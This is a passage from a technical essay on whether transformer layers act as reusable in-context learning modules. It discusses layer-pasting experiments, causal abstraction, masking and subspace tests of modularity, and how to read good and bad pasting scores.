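*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) shows that a lot can depend on format. Parra trained small GPT-2 models on either children's stories or one of four kinds of computer code, then copied layers from a story-trained model into code-trained ones. The score, measured near the end of the network, was the correlation between the brain responses of people reading sentences and the responses predicted from the model's activations.

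The story-trained model scored 0.114. When Parra copied all 12 of that model's layers into the code-trained models but kept their own embeddings, three of the four stayed near 0.07 and the fourth fell to −0.01. Copying the story-trained embeddings and only the first four layers brought every model up to 0.114.

A full set of trained layers can lose its advantage when its input arrives in the wrong format. Parra warns that, without a trained joining map, a transplant may fail because of this mismatch even if the layers have something useful to transfer. The evidence is limited to one donor and one receiving model for each kind of code, and brain prediction is not a task the layers perform.

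### Why no in-context learner has been isolated

These experiments support a modest claim about reusable computation. Attention heads trained on text can match and retrieve items in data that isn't text, and some layers keep working in a related model if their input has the right format. Isolating an in-context learner requires more. The original lower layers have to be gone, the rule has to change with each prompt, and untrained layers have to fail. The experiments that come closest each miss something:

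| Experiment | Are the original lower layers gone? | Does each prompt bring something new to learn? | Comparison with untrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, regression | Yes | Yes, a new w | None |
| *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, frozen GPT-2 | No | Yes, a new rule | Untrained layers did much worse |
| *Borrowed Geometry*, associative recall | Yes | Yes, new items to recall | None reported |
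| *Borrowed Geometry*, Rule 90 | Yes | No | Untrained layers failed |
| Zhu and colleagues, translation | No | Yes, in training; fixed rules in the layer exchange | None |

Associative recall also requires less of the network than regression does. In recall, the network only has to find an answer that is already in the prompt, whereas in regression it has to combine many examples into an estimate that no single example contains.

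Conjunctions would make a better test for a language model. With seven bits there are only 3⁷ = 2,187 of them, since each bit must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter. If all are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal predictor keeps those that fit every example so far and predicts the label that most of them give. Intact language models seem able to do the task. In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B received the bits as ordinary text, with no adapter, and matched or beat nearest-neighbor prediction on up to seven bits.

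The experimenter would discard the language model's lower block and train a linear adapter that handles each input and each label separately. The original output map could stay frozen, because the model already has tokens for 0 and 1, and the prediction would be whichever of the two scores higher. An untrained upper block would need the same adapter and its own learning-rate search.

Choosing where to cut would be harder than in the regression network, where probes for Φ(x) suggested a place. A language model has no known Φ for this task, so the experimenter would have to try many cuts. If accuracy stayed near the optimum until the cut passed a certain layer and then dropped, the layers just before that point would be the ones the learner needs.

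## Does a good score show that the block is a module?

Calling the upper block a module can involve up to three claims: that the block can perform linear regression without the lower block (capacity), that the intact network relies on the block for its own regression on Φ(x) (use), and that the regression happens only in that block (exclusivity). A good pasting score is direct evidence only for capacity. The other two claims require premises that pasting does not test.

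| Claim | What a good pasting score contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Direct evidence | Neither the adapter nor an untrained block explains the score |
| Use | Shows that it is possible | On the original task, the lower block leaves the regression undone and the upper block does it from its normal activations |
| Exclusivity | Almost nothing | No other part of the network performs the regression or could take it over |

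### From capacity to use

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a standard for deciding whether a system carries out a given algorithm. It requires a fixed translation τ from the states of the system L to the variables of the algorithm H. Each change i to the system must also correspond to a change ω(i) to the algorithm, such that

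τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i)).

In other words, if we change the system and translate the result, we get the same answer as if we make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run it. Correct outputs on ordinary inputs satisfy only a small part of this condition. The most important changes are those made partway through the computation.

For the regression network, the proposed algorithm computes Φ(x) for every input, estimates w from the examples, and multiplies the estimate by the new input's Φ(x). One test would change the part of the activation at the cut that represents Φ(x) for a single example. Suppose Φ(x) is one-dimensional, there is no noise, and there is one example, with Φ(x) = 1 and label 3. If the new input also has Φ(x) = 1, the prediction should be 3. Changing the example's Φ(x) to 2 lowers the estimate of w to 1.5, so the prediction should fall to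 1.5.

Passing that test is not enough to show that the block is a module. In the two-block toy model, an upper block that normally contributes nothing would also pass, because it would correct the lower block's answer as soon as the example changed. The experimenter also has to remove the upper block's updates and check that the network can no longer predict the labels. Training a new output map on the activations at the cut would show whether the lower block had already computed the answer in a form that the original output map cannot decode.

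The choice of translation also affects the conclusion. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that compares A₁ with A₂ and A₃ with A₄, then compares the two results. A second circuit computes the first comparison and the final answer directly, without comparing A₃ with A₄. Yet a one-to-one relabeling turns the second circuit into the first, because the two values it computes determine the result of the missing comparison. An experimenter who wants to locate a computation should therefore fix the translation before seeing the results.

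*Borrowed Geometry* presents evidence that some attention heads matter both for matching words in English and for tasks without text, but it leaves open whether they compute the same variable in both. Patching one of these heads with its activations from another prompt disrupted associative recall but did not transfer that prompt's answer.

### How researchers have measured modularity

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a module as the set of weights a trained network needs for one function. To find these weights, they freeze the network and train a mask that keeps or removes each weight. A penalty favors removing weights that the function does not need. The mask cannot rescale weights, because rescaling might create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

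They look for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights for a function wherever that function occurs.

Networks that learned to add and multiply showed some specialization, mostly in the hidden layers. To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. One adder could have computed both sums. The table gives the accuracy after masking.

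| Weights kept | Feedforward, a + b | Feedforward, c + d | Recurrent, a + b | Recurrent, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition in two separate parts. Either part would pass a test of whether it can add, even though the network also adds in the other. Similarly, a block could get a good pasting score even if another part of the network can also learn.

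Csordás and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to pasting. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were shuffled. A new first layer could undo each shuffle and let the later layers do the same work, so they retrained the first layer for every task. They froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used. The network still reused few of these frozen weights on new tasks until it ran out of free ones. When they biased the masks toward the frozen weights, the network reused significantly more of them in the later layers.

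A pasting experiment also forces reuse, because only the adapter can change. It can show that a block is reusable, but not that training would have reused it.

#### Modules that do not follow neurons

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, divide activations rather than weights. They distinguish three ways in which two functions can be separate:

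- **Unit-level:** the functions use different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** the functions use different subspaces, which become separate sets of coordinates after a rotation.
- **Linear:** the functions use different subspaces that need not be at right angles, so separating them may also take stretching or shearing.

The test is a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience in which removing each of two parts impairs a different function and leaves the other intact. Saha and colleagues score it by subtracting the larger unintended loss in accuracy from the smaller intended loss. If the intended losses are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended losses are 5 and 10, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Negative results count as 0.

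One study trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that have no computation in common. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and the other was to report the stronger of two stimuli. The results depended on whether each neuron applied softplus or tanh to its input.

| Division | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
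| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linearly separable subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh network has no modules when judged by its neurons, but its subspaces separate the tasks fairly well. A flexible linear map could have produced this separation itself, so the controls are important. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, the best linear score was only 0.05. In networks trained on a different pair of decisions, about motion and color, learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

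Probes had the same limitation in the motion and color networks. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion or color signal well (R² of about 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues used ablation only on the recurrent networks. For image and language models, they tested whether an item's nearest neighbors in a subspace shared the intended property, such as grammatical structure or meaning. This is good evidence that the information is separable, but it doesn't show that the models use the subspaces separately.

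### Where a division by depth fits

Subspaces divide the activations within a layer, whereas a cut separates earlier layers from later ones. In the language-model results, syntax and meaning were separable at every depth, so no cut between layers would have isolated either one.

In the terms of Csordás and colleagues, a cut is a very coarse mask. It keeps every weight in layers 5 to 12 and removes every weight in layers 1 to 4, whatever those weights do. If the upper layers perform repeated gradient steps, there is also little reuse within the block, because each layer has its own weights and must learn its own version of the step.

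Some networks specialize by depth. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers on five related arithmetic rules. They kept only the weights most important for one rule. The reduced network still did well on that rule but did worse on the others. Like pasting, this tests whether part of the network is sufficient, but without training an adapter.

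The early layers mostly served several rules, while the deepest became specialized. On a scale where higher values mean that weights matter for fewer rules, the third layer's median score rose from 0.52 to 0.88 during training. This network had a strong penalty on large weights, which pushes unneeded ones to zero. Without the penalty, the third layer ended at 0.28, about the same as the first. Guo and colleagues describe no such penalty, so the division between layers may be less distinct in their network.

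The architecture can also affect which layers learn a function. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* studies networks whose first layers consist of separate modules, followed by fully connected layers. The modular part learned the component functions when it had at least two layers, but when it was shallower, the fully connected layers learned part of them.

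 The boundary in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) therefore depended partly on how many layers each part had.

#### A double dissociation for the two blocks

A double dissociation is harder to show when one function feeds the other. Removing the lower block from the intact network ruins the predictions even if that block does no regression, because the upper block no longer receives Φ(x). Each block therefore has to be tested separately on each function. Guo and colleagues have evidence for two of the four combinations:

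| Block | Computing Φ(x) | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Lower block alone | Yes, according to the probes | Not tested |
| Upper block alone | Not tested | Nearly optimal with a transformer-layer adapter |

The missing tests would be simple variations on pasting. One would test the lower block by freezing layers 1 to 4 and training a linear adapter and a new output map on plain linear regression. The other would test the upper block by training the usual linear adapter on the original task, where labels depend on Φ(x). A linear adapter cannot compute Φ, so if the score beat the best linear method on the raw inputs, the upper block would have to supply some of the nonlinearity. If both blocks did poorly on these tests, they would be specialized.

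### Moving the cut

Guo and colleagues pasted at only one cut, which they chose from the probe curves. A good score there doesn't establish that the cut is a module boundary, because cuts after layer 3 or layer 6 might have worked just as well. Pasting at every cut would give a curve of scores by layer, though its shape would have to be interpreted carefully.

Suppose the regression really does begin at layer 5, and each layer from 5 to 12 halves the remaining error in w. Without noise, and with a risk of 1 for guessing zero, the risk depends on the number of layers kept:

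| Layers kept | Risk |
|---|---|
| 5 to 12 | 0.00002 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.004 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.06 |
| 12 only | 0.25 |

The score barely changes until the cut is well past the place where the regression begins. Moving the cut later therefore shows how many layers are enough, but not where the learner starts.

Moving the cut earlier is more informative about the boundary. The pasted block would then include layers that normally help compute Φ(x), and these should distort the plain inputs. A sharp rise in risk as soon as the block included layer 4 would be good evidence of a boundary. A flat curve would be ambiguous, because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, and the adapter might learn to put x along directions that the extra layers don't change.

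Each cut would need its own untrained block of the same depth and its own learning-rate search, since an adapter may be harder to train through more frozen layers. The sweep should also cover several networks, because Guo and colleagues found a strong separation only in certain runs. In their example, a network with a four-layer Φ computed the representation by layer 5, copied it at layer 6 and began the regression at layer 7. The network they pasted had a three-layer Φ. When they trained a network on three such representations at once, Φ(x) was easiest to read after layer 3 instead of layer 4, so the boundary can move even when the depth of Φ stays the same.

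*Borrowed Geometry* comes closest to a published sweep. It used different slices of Gemma to control a simulated walking robot. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Frozen Gemma layers | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 29 | 76.2 | 0.8 |
| 25 to 29 | 77.8 | 0.6 |
| 26 to 28 | 74.5 | 2.3 |
| 26 and 27 | 75.6 | 3.2 |
| 24 only | 73.8 | 8.0 |
| 26 only | 65.9 | 15.9 |
| 27 only | 65.9 | 18.3 |

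These results show no sharp boundary. Layer 24 alone scored almost as well as all six layers together, but removing it from the six did no harm. An untrained five-layer slice scored 63.1, so much of the performance did not depend on Gemma's training. The task also does not require learning a new rule from each prompt, so the results only suggest what a sweep might look like.

### What does a bad score mean?

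A good score shows that at least one adapter makes the block work, but a bad score doesn't show that no adapter can. The block may contain no learner, but the adapter may also have been too weak, its training may have failed, or the cut may have removed part of the learner.

A good score can be stronger evidence for a learner than a bad score is against one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment has a 50 percent chance of giving a good score if the block contains a learner and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. A good score then multiplies the odds of a learner by 0.50/0.05 = 10, while a bad score multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, which roughly halves them. The advantage of a good score depends on the controls. If an untrained block had a 25 percent chance of scoring well, a good score would only double the odds.

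With linear adapters alone, the original experiment would itself have looked like a partial failure.

Repeated failure with different methods is more informative. On the task with nested brackets, Bektursun tried five ways of using the Gemma layers and also tried slices of 6, 12 and 18 layers, but the error hardly changed. *Borrowed Geometry* still attributes its failures to current extraction methods rather than a missing structure. That caution is reasonable because most of the variations changed what the experimenter read from the layers, not how the input entered them.

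A positive control would make failures easier to interpret. The experimenter could train a network on plain linear regression, discard only its linear input map, and train a linear adapter in its place. A good adapter exists, because the discarded map was one. If training doesn't find one, we can't conclude much about another block from its bad score.

### The case for a module

The argument for reading the 2023 result as modular is that theory, probes and pasting all support the same two-stage design. Theorem 1 shows that the design is possible, and the probes detected its steps in the predicted order. The pasting experiment tested a prediction that could have failed. Layers 5 to 12 had never been trained on plain linear regression, yet they came close to the optimum after a single new layer replaced layers 1 to 4.

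The task also favors this division, because w varies while Φ stays fixed. Anyone who denies that there are two stages has to explain why layers trained only with Φ work so well without Φ.

### The case against

The three kinds of evidence are less independent than they appear. Guo and colleagues used the theorem to decide what to probe for, then used the probe results to decide where to cut. Pasting at that cut could confirm that the upper layers can perform regression, but not that the cut marks a boundary.

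A network without a clean division could produce the same results. Its lower layers might start the regression while Φ(x) is still incomplete, and its upper layers might keep refining both. Φ(x) would still become readable before the ridge prediction did, and eight layers trained so heavily on regression might still solve the plain version. The ridge prediction's probe error fell steadily through the network, which is as consistent with this account as with two stages.

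The best score also required an adapter that could combine examples, and there was no untrained block for comparison. Both problems weaken even the claim of capacity, although the linear adapters' better-than-trivial scores still support a limited version of it. On the claim of use, the probes make the two-stage account the more plausible one, but only an intervention on the intact network could confirm it. There is no direct evidence for or against exclusivity, because nobody has tested whether the lower block can also do regression.
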